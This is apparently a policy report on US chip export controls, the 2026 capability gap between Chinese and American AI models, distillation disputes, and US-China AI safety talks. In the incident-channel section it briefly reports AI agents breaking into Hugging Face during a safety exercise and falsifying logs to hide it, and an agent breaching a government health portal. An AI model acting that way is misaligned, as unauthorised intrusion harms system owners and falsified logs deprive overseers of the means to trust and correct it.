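Beijing had spent much of 2026 keeping licensed H200s out of the mainland, yet it protested when Washington restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were using abroad. By renting chips, Chinese developers can train on the best American hardware while Beijing reserves the home market for Huawei and its rivals. Access to rented chips may therefore be worth more to Beijing in a negotiation than the H200 was, and case-by-case licensing lets Washington grant that access in stages and withdraw it later. There is no public sign that either government has proposed such an exchange.

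## Late 2026: what the controls have cost Chinese AI developers

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were about six or seven months behind the best American ones on the broadest measures. This lag was the most direct evidence of how much the United States had slowed Chinese AI, though the chip controls were only one of its causes. Some developers expected the November rule on rented chips to lengthen the lag. American companies and officials had also begun to restrict access to American models.

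### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The index begins in January 2023, three months after the first general controls on AI chips, so it cannot be used to compare the gap before and after the controls.

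Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed closed models by an average of four months. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters. Comparing open-weight and closed models is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The four-month estimate is lenient, since it treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's advantage is statistically significant. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which equals about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024.

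The choice of method matters because developers release models only every few months, and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it or just below it, but one choice overstates the lag and the other understates it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare trend lines.

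Epoch AI warns that its estimate for 2026 may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so those models have no score.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro lags vary with who tests it. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put it at about eight months (CAISI 2026). CAISI may have some interest in the result, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and was instructed to evaluate Chinese models under President Trump's AI plan. But its figure is close to Epoch AI's stricter estimates.

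Reports that give the gap as a percentage make it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that it fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. These percentages depend on the scale of the test. On Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, a gap of 8 points was about 5 percent of the top score but corresponded to a lag of seven months. GPT-4, by then three years old and far less capable, trailed the leader by only 21 percent.

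### Kimi K3 and the later rankings

In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and many observers thought the gap had nearly closed. The ranking site Arena put K3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the front end, or visible part, of websites and apps (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). K3 also scored 57 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind the same two models (Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026)).

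Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thought K3 had cut the lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up. Zvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, arguing that the model did better on benchmarks than it was likely to do in practice. He also noted that a preliminary, unofficial estimate put K3's capability index score exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

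Cyber tests support the sceptics. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured how well open-weight models find and exploit software weaknesses. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that these models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to complete many steps in a row.

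AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it scored 32 percent on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

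The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not use those models this way. CAISI also cautions that K3's overall cyber score is unusually uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark. Even so, K3 has not caught up in general, since it beats its American rivals at building websites but falls this far behind them at hacking.

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 47 is not comparable with K3's 57 in July, because Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. But K3 had been close to the top in July, and now models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked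 between Claude Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the shortage does to research and service

A shortage of chips can seriously harm a developer that stays within seven months of the frontier, by forcing it to run fewer experiments or turn customers away. The table gives Epoch AI's index scores and its estimates of training compute.

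| Model | Country | Released | Index score | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 126 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 133 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 147 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Kimi K2.5 used less than twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 did about a year earlier, and under a third as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Alibaba's largest model of 2025 used more, perhaps 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but their lead over the Chinese models in computation is too large for errors of a few tens of percent to matter. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computation, so the Chinese models' low computation partly reflects their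 developers' skill.

Chinese executives have described the shortage publicly. In November 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. Liang Wenfeng also reportedly complained about how few Huawei chips DeepSeek received. Executives who want more chips or public money have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also have reason to play it down to reassure investors.

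Users have noticed the shortage mainly when companies restrict access, as DeepSeek did in early 2025 and Zhipu did a year later. The shortage may also make service slower, because Chinese chips read their memory more slowly than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware gives 4 terabytes per second for Huawei's 950DT and at least 19 for Nvidia's Rubin R200. A provider can partly compensate by spreading a model over more chips, but Chinese providers are short of chips.

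The shortage has not made Chinese models expensive. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. El Financiero's version of the article, *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), gives the cost as $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so American companies can match Chinese prices when they offer a smaller model. Low prices don't prove that chips are plentiful, because Chinese models need less computation per answer, competition keeps prices down, and a company short of chips can charge little and limit how many customers it accepts.

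The November rule on rented chips could add long delays. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If it loses all overseas access, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, because the compute available in China could not replace what it lost. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then be delayed until mid-2027. The Information has reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

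Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It reportedly also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia (GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*). Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late and could slip further, into 2027. The rule can hardly have caused the initial delay, since it took effect only on 19 November and Zhipu had planned to release the model that month. All of this comes from anonymous insiders, and the longest projected delays are based on BIS granting no licences.

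### How many months a tenfold shortage is worth

A simple calculation gives some idea of how long the lag ought to be. Suppose American developers increase the computation in their largest training runs fivefold a year, Chinese developers do the same, and the Chinese always have a tenth as much. If results depended only on computation, the lag would be the time it takes for a training run to grow tenfold:

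lag = ln(10) ÷ ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

That is more than twice the lag that Epoch AI observes. A lag of seven months would correspond to only about a 2.6-fold shortage.

The simplest correction is to include better training methods, which reduce the computation needed for a given result. If methods available to both countries cut that requirement threefold a year while the supply of computation grows fivefold, a follower's effective computation grows fifteenfold a year. The lag then falls to ln(10) ÷ ln(15) years, or about 10 months. The threefold rate is an assumption, but even a much lower one would shorten the lag.

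The size of the shortage is uncertain too. Epoch AI's shares for April 2025 imply that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. American companies have been building very quickly, which may explain some of the difference, but the two figures may also count different things.

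| China's shortage | Lag from computation alone | Lag with shared improvements in methods |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 12 months |

With a fivefold shortage and shared methods, the calculation matches the observed lag. With a larger shortage, something else must be helping Chinese developers.

Some of that help comes from Chinese engineering. American labs can copy methods like DeepSeek's, but a company that has to economise may apply them sooner and more thoroughly. Publication also helps, because a follower that knows a method works can skip many of the experiments the leader had to run, even if it has to work out the details itself. OpenAI's first reasoning model helped competitors this way before anyone outside the company knew how it was trained.

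A national total is also a poor guide to what one lab can use for training. American companies divide their chips among several competing labs and hundreds of millions of users. A Chinese lab with fewer customers can put more of its chips into one model, although Justin Lin's remarks suggest this is no longer easy for Alibaba.

Smuggled and rented chips, which by one estimate make up about half of China's compute, are part of the explanation if the measured shortage leaves them out. The calculation also gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing them: halving China's compute would add three months to the lag with shared improvements in methods, or five months without them. Moonshot fears a delay of roughly similar length for K4, from January 2027 on its usual schedule to mid-2027. The comparison is loose because Moonshot depends on rented chips more than the average Chinese developer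 does.

Finally, the true lag may be longer than the measured one. K3's uneven results suggest that Chinese developers do best on the popular tasks for which they can find tests and examples. If the lag on less familiar tasks is closer to ten months than seven, much of the discrepancy disappears.

### Money, talent and US investment limits

Chinese developers would have fewer chips than American ones even if they could buy freely, because they have less money. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba's original three-year budget for AI and cloud infrastructure was smaller than Meta's capital budget for 2025 alone. The controls may have caused some of this gap, since a company that turns customers away for lack of chips earns less. But Chinese customers also pay less for software, and developers have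 trouble charging for models they also release for free.

Talent explains less of the gap between Chinese and American AI developers than chips do. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. American labs still employ many of the others. Access to chips also affects where researchers work, because they prefer employers that can run their experiments.

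Washington has also restricted American investment. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from many private investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10^25 training operations. Americans must report investments in companies whose models use more than 10^23. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 fall between these thresholds, so the amount of training computation alone would not have triggered the ban for either. Models trained with more computation than K2.5 could exceed the upper threshold. The rule is stricter for companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, but generally exempts publicly traded shares. Congress wrote similar limits into law in December 2025.

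The investment limits have probably mattered much less than the chip controls. Chinese models were seven months behind on average before the limits could have had much effect. Neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek seems to have been short of money, though American venture capital might also have brought useful contacts. A Chinese developer with enough money still cannot lawfully import Nvidia's best processors.

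### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Releasing a model openly appeals to a company short of chips, because other people then supply the hardware to run it. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero. The American startup Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai.

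A study by Jin and colleagues linked US controls to greater Chinese use of open model code. They interpret open models as a form of resilience, since Washington cannot cut off a model that a company already runs on its own machines. But they also show that official support for openness came before the controls. A 2015 Chinese strategy for the internet economy encouraged open innovation, and the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities.

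Commercial motives explain much of the rest. A lesser-known developer can win users by giving away what its rivals sell. Meta tried this with its Llama models while it had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Zhipu and Moonshot became more open around the time of DeepSeek's success, which gave them an example to follow as well as a competitor. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, has kept some of its strongest models closed, including the larger Qwen 4. If the chip shortage were the main reason for openness, Alibaba would probably publish its best models too.

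The controls probably made Chinese models cheaper to run and somewhat more open than they would otherwise have been. The evidence is stronger for efficiency, because DeepSeek's engineers named particular hardware limits that their designs worked around. Foreign customers gained from both effects, and the United States lost some of the market it had hoped to dominate. But few organisations can run K3 on their own, because its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 20 H200s.

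### The dispute over distillation

American companies can also slow Chinese developers by protecting their models' outputs. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, spares a developer some of the trial and error of finding out what good answers look like. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their outputs to train competing models.

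In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for the performance of its K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the architecture.

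Both could be partly right. If each exchange contained about 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would total about 200 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. That is far too little to replace a main training run, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 itself. But it is a lot of material for the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, because good examples for that stage are expensive to produce.

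Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check their attributions, but other evidence makes the accusations hard to dismiss. According to GSMinfo, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models are trained on the answers of American ones. K3's weakness at hacking also fits the accusations, since American models refuse many hacking requests and a model trained on their answers would have few examples to learn from. A shortage of suitable training data or compute could produce the same weakness.

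The best evidence that distillation mattered is that Chinese developers reportedly slowed down when it became harder. American companies have improved their detection of suspicious accounts and hide more of their models' reasoning. One of the insiders quoted in The Business Times blamed these safeguards for part of GLM-5.5's delay. Another said they had slowed Moonshot too, and GSMinfo reports that the company has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, the safeguards are only as effective as those of the least careful American developer. Tom's Hardware guesses that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder still.

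### The licence order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to finished models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The apparent reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model could independently find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

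Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department authorised releases to some trusted partners, and Fable 5 was back in use by the time Bloomberg Businessweek compared July's leading models.

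Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, so the order changed little for those that obeyed Anthropic's terms. It interrupted anyone distilling the models through disguised accounts, but only while the models were unavailable. Chinese developers also had their own models to fall back on, unlike many of the hospitals, banks and public agencies in allied countries.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which withholding an AI system gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. Its baseline assumes that attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders 1.43, which would give the attackers a head start of about four and a half months. Commey stresses that withholding can still be the better policy, because releasing a model also helps criminals who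 could not have found a substitute. The argument only partly applies to the June order, since Washington could have exempted allied defenders from the start.

The order had serious drawbacks and little visible effect in slowing China. It also gave foreign governments a reason to want models that no one can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge, and the strongest of those are Chinese. Access to Mythos might interest Beijing for cyber defence, which could make it a bargaining tool, but there is no public sign that either side has discussed it.

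### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

K3's success raised the possibility that the Trump administration would ban Chinese models in the United States. El Financiero expects a ban to be unpopular with the American companies that now depend on them. Ben Cera, Polsia's founder, said he would use Anthropic's models if cost didn't matter.

The US government could keep Chinese models out of its own systems fairly easily, and it could order cloud companies to stop offering them. It would have more trouble stopping private use, because a company that has downloaded the parameters needs nothing more from China. Jin and colleagues found that US patents rarely mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies often refer to them in their papers. Some companies may already prefer not to say which models they use, and a ban would give them more reason to hide it.

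The case for limiting sensitive uses, where a hidden flaw or bias in a model could do serious damage, is stronger than the case for a general ban. A general ban would do little to slow Chinese developers, since it would not take away any of their chips and they earn little from Americans who run free copies. It would reduce their influence over the software that others build, and threatening a ban might have more effect once Chinese companies depend on paying foreign customers.

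## 2026: AI safety agreements while the controls tightened

The US and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after a lull that began when Biden left office. By December they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. During the same year, Washington licensed one Nvidia chip for export to China but restricted other routes to American computing power. The sharpest restriction came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. These events are evidence about Washington's power to win concessions from Beijing, but not about its power to slow Chinese AI.

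### Mythos and the May summit

Few people in Washington initially wanted formal talks with China on governing AI. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May that policymakers gave the idea almost no support because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. In April, the White House had accused Chinese companies and individuals of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not claim that Beijing had approved this.

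Anthropic's Mythos, which Washington later restricted because of its skill at finding software flaws, alarmed both governments, officials told the newspaper. They said the two sides had quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump's visit to Beijing in May but had not yet decided how formal it should be. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

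Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China for Trump, gave a different reason for the talks. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He planned to base rules for AI on American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". This was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who already suspected American motives.

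### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of any AI incident serious enough to threaten national security. They reportedly also planned to raise AI-driven cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

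Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), dealt with AI in one sentence and did not mention the American proposal.

Five days later the White House published the results of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident or say what governments would have to disclose.

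It did claim that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". However, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that on 28 September Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". Guo said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges, but he wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

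The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected that idea, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent had a fairly ambitious agenda, suggesting that later talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

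### What an incident channel would need

By autumn there were real incidents to discuss. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia also reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American AI agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation.

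Paul Triolo told VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

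His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government has good reason to report an accident that could be mistaken for an attack, but no reason to report an attack it ordered. She thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The reporting threshold is also a problem for the companies. A low threshold could lead to reports that reveal what a laboratory is developing and where its security is weak, while a high one might mean that a warning comes too late to help. Triolo thought the channel could survive periods of tension only if the governments found a way to protect sensitive information.

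### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

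Six days later BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Bessent's department had helped draft the rule while he was leading the AI dialogue with Beijing, and China's Commerce Ministry later described it as a breach of the leaders' understandings. Either Bessent did not expect the rule to damage the dialogue or he thought it was worth the risk.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on 19 November and lasted about an hour. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told her that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls.

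The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", he said, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times). As announced, the agreement goes well beyond the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

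VOA found, however, that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so the only evidence for it is what American officials have said. The leaders were able to produce a text on nuclear war the same day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

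Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not reply to a request for details, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

Bessent's wording is loose enough that an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as a human being involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military hoped to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that unless governments specify which decisions a human must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

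### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether another round of the dialogue took place by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, without naming a source, that both governments had confirmed one for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of a meeting on or after the 27th.

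Reports differ even on which round it would have been. United Daily News counts the New York talks in September as the first round, which fits the White House's reference to a "next" meeting, while The Express Tribune expected the first talks in November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but an exchange in an hour-long summit can't replace a meeting between technical officials.

### How deep the agreements go

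AI safety agreements can be ranked by how much they require of each government. Talking requires almost nothing, while reporting incidents to the other side means admitting failures. Shared testing reveals how capable a country's models are. Binding limits would force developers to give something up, and verification would let outsiders check compliance. The table shows where the results of 2026 fall on that scale.

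| Result | Depth | What Washington confirms | What Beijing confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Talk | Agreed in September, next meeting by November | Willing to continue the exchanges |
| Incident channel | Notification | Agreed in September, no published threshold | Chinese media report the agreement, but officials have not explained how it would work |
| Exchange of testing methods | A first step towards shared testing | Bessent expected it | No known confirmation |
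| Human involvement in major military action | A limit, but neither written nor binding | Bessent says the leaders agreed | No known written confirmation |
| Joint guardrails or regulations | Talk | Trump says both leaders want them | No known confirmation |
| Verification | None | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

The notification agreement would be more demanding than anything Biden's officials obtained on AI safety if the governments put it into practice. There is no public evidence that either government has sent a warning through the channel or appointed staff to run it.

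Chris McGuire, the former US official who favours strict controls, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about risk. Neither expected the talks to restrain AI developers any time soon.

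### China's own rules and its other partners

China regulates AI for its own reasons, not as a concession to the United States. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. They have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules deal mainly with content and social order, though some of the procedures could also be used to check for more dangerous capabilities.

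Beijing also promotes its own international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. The proposal fits the preference for broad international governance that Guo expressed in September, since a broad forum lets China win support from developing countries that have little say in US-China talks. Washington would find it hard to join such a body while rejecting global governance of AI.

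The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposed that Washington and Beijing next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. His proposal resembles the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described two weeks earlier. It would let the two governments compare their existing rules without agreeing on a new institution.

In late November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, even though the Netherlands restricts China's access to technology. The two countries also called for continued dialogue on export controls, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Egyptian outlet El Balad. Huang Jing, who teaches at Shanghai International Studies University, said managing the risks of military AI had become urgent and called the topic's inclusion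 in the statement a very positive signal.

China signed a written statement on military AI with the Netherlands, which it had not done with the United States in Shenzhen, even though the Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China for years and was still in a dispute with a Chinese company over Nexperia. China likely signed in part because it hoped to gain from the relationship. The Dutch foreign minister had just said that export controls were his country's own decision and that a US bill to tighten limits on chipmaking equipment should not pass.

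### Does pressure help or hinder cooperation?

People who disagree about the chip controls tend to hold one of three views on how the controls affect safety diplomacy. Some think pressure deters cooperation, some think pressure produces cooperation, and others think the controls matter little because governments cooperate when AI frightens them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
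|---|---|---|
| Pressure deters cooperation | Talks resume when Washington loosens the controls and stop when it tightens them | No AI talks followed the approval of H20 sales in July 2025 or H200 sales in December; the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip rule |
| Pressure produces cooperation | Beijing offers safety commitments in return for looser controls, and loses interest when it gets chips | Talks revived while Washington was licensing H200s; Beijing made no known offer of this kind |
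| Dangerous AI produces cooperation | Talks follow alarming models or incidents and deal with the same dangers | Talks revived after Mythos; the United States proposed incident warnings two months after the Hugging Face attack |

The November rule is the hardest to reconcile with the view that pressure deters cooperation. Beijing objected strongly, yet Xi met Trump three days later, and the following week China extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States. But China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and cancelling a meeting with Trump, one of its main guests, would have been embarrassing. A technical meeting a week later would have been much easier to cancel. If Beijing did cancel the round due on 27 November because of the chip rule, the case that pressure deters cooperation will be much stronger.

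Pressure might also limit how much the governments agree on without stopping the talks. The shallow results of 2026 are consistent with this, but Washington was not asking for much more, so the results would probably have been modest even without the chip controls. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Kratsios opposed anything resembling global governance.

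There is little evidence so far that pressure produces cooperation. Washington did not offer to relax the controls in exchange for safety commitments, so Beijing had no such deal to accept. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that China was allowed to buy, which suggests that offering more of them would have gained Washington little.

Fear of dangerous AI explains the timing better. Given Mehta's description of opinion in Washington, the talks seem unlikely to have revived in May without Mythos. The proposed warning system also dealt with the kind of accident that had happened in July. Fear explains the military agreement less well, since that agreement resembles the earlier Lima understanding and doesn't follow any known incident.

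Mythos complicates the comparison because it was dangerous and also showed that the United States was ahead. Chinese officials may have wanted talks because the model threatened their banks and hospitals, or because it convinced them that they were falling behind. The public record does not show how much each motive mattered. If the chip controls helped create the American lead, they may have contributed indirectly to China's interest in talking.

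There have also been only two periods of official talks on AI since 2023, under two US presidents with different policies. Every announced result in 2026 came at or shortly after a meeting between Trump and Xi, and those meetings were mainly about trade. The trade truce may have made AI talks possible regardless of how dangerous either government thought AI was. The evidence shows that new chip controls don't always stop safety talks, but it is too thin to show how much further the talks might have gone without the controls.

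### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of the controls argue that a large American lead makes AI safer because it gives American developers time to slow down when a model looks dangerous and gives Beijing a reason to accept limits.

If American models are seven months ahead, American developers could spend three months on extra testing and still be four months ahead. If the two countries were level, the same delay would put China ahead, and few American officials would accept that. A three-month pause might shrink an American lead by less than three months, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

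The bargaining argument depends on what Beijing expects. A government that thinks it is losing has good reason to want limits on the leading country, especially if that country's models could break into its own computer systems. Bill Drexel made a version of this argument in 2023, and Remler's account of Chinese despair over Mythos gives it some support. Bessent assumed something similar when he said there would be no talks if China were ahead.

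Both arguments have weaknesses. A lead makes AI safer only if the leading side uses some of it for safety work, and Trump cited the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails. "Whoever wins SI wins", he told reporters after Shenzhen. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because their models were the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones, an argument that would rule out slowing down at any point.

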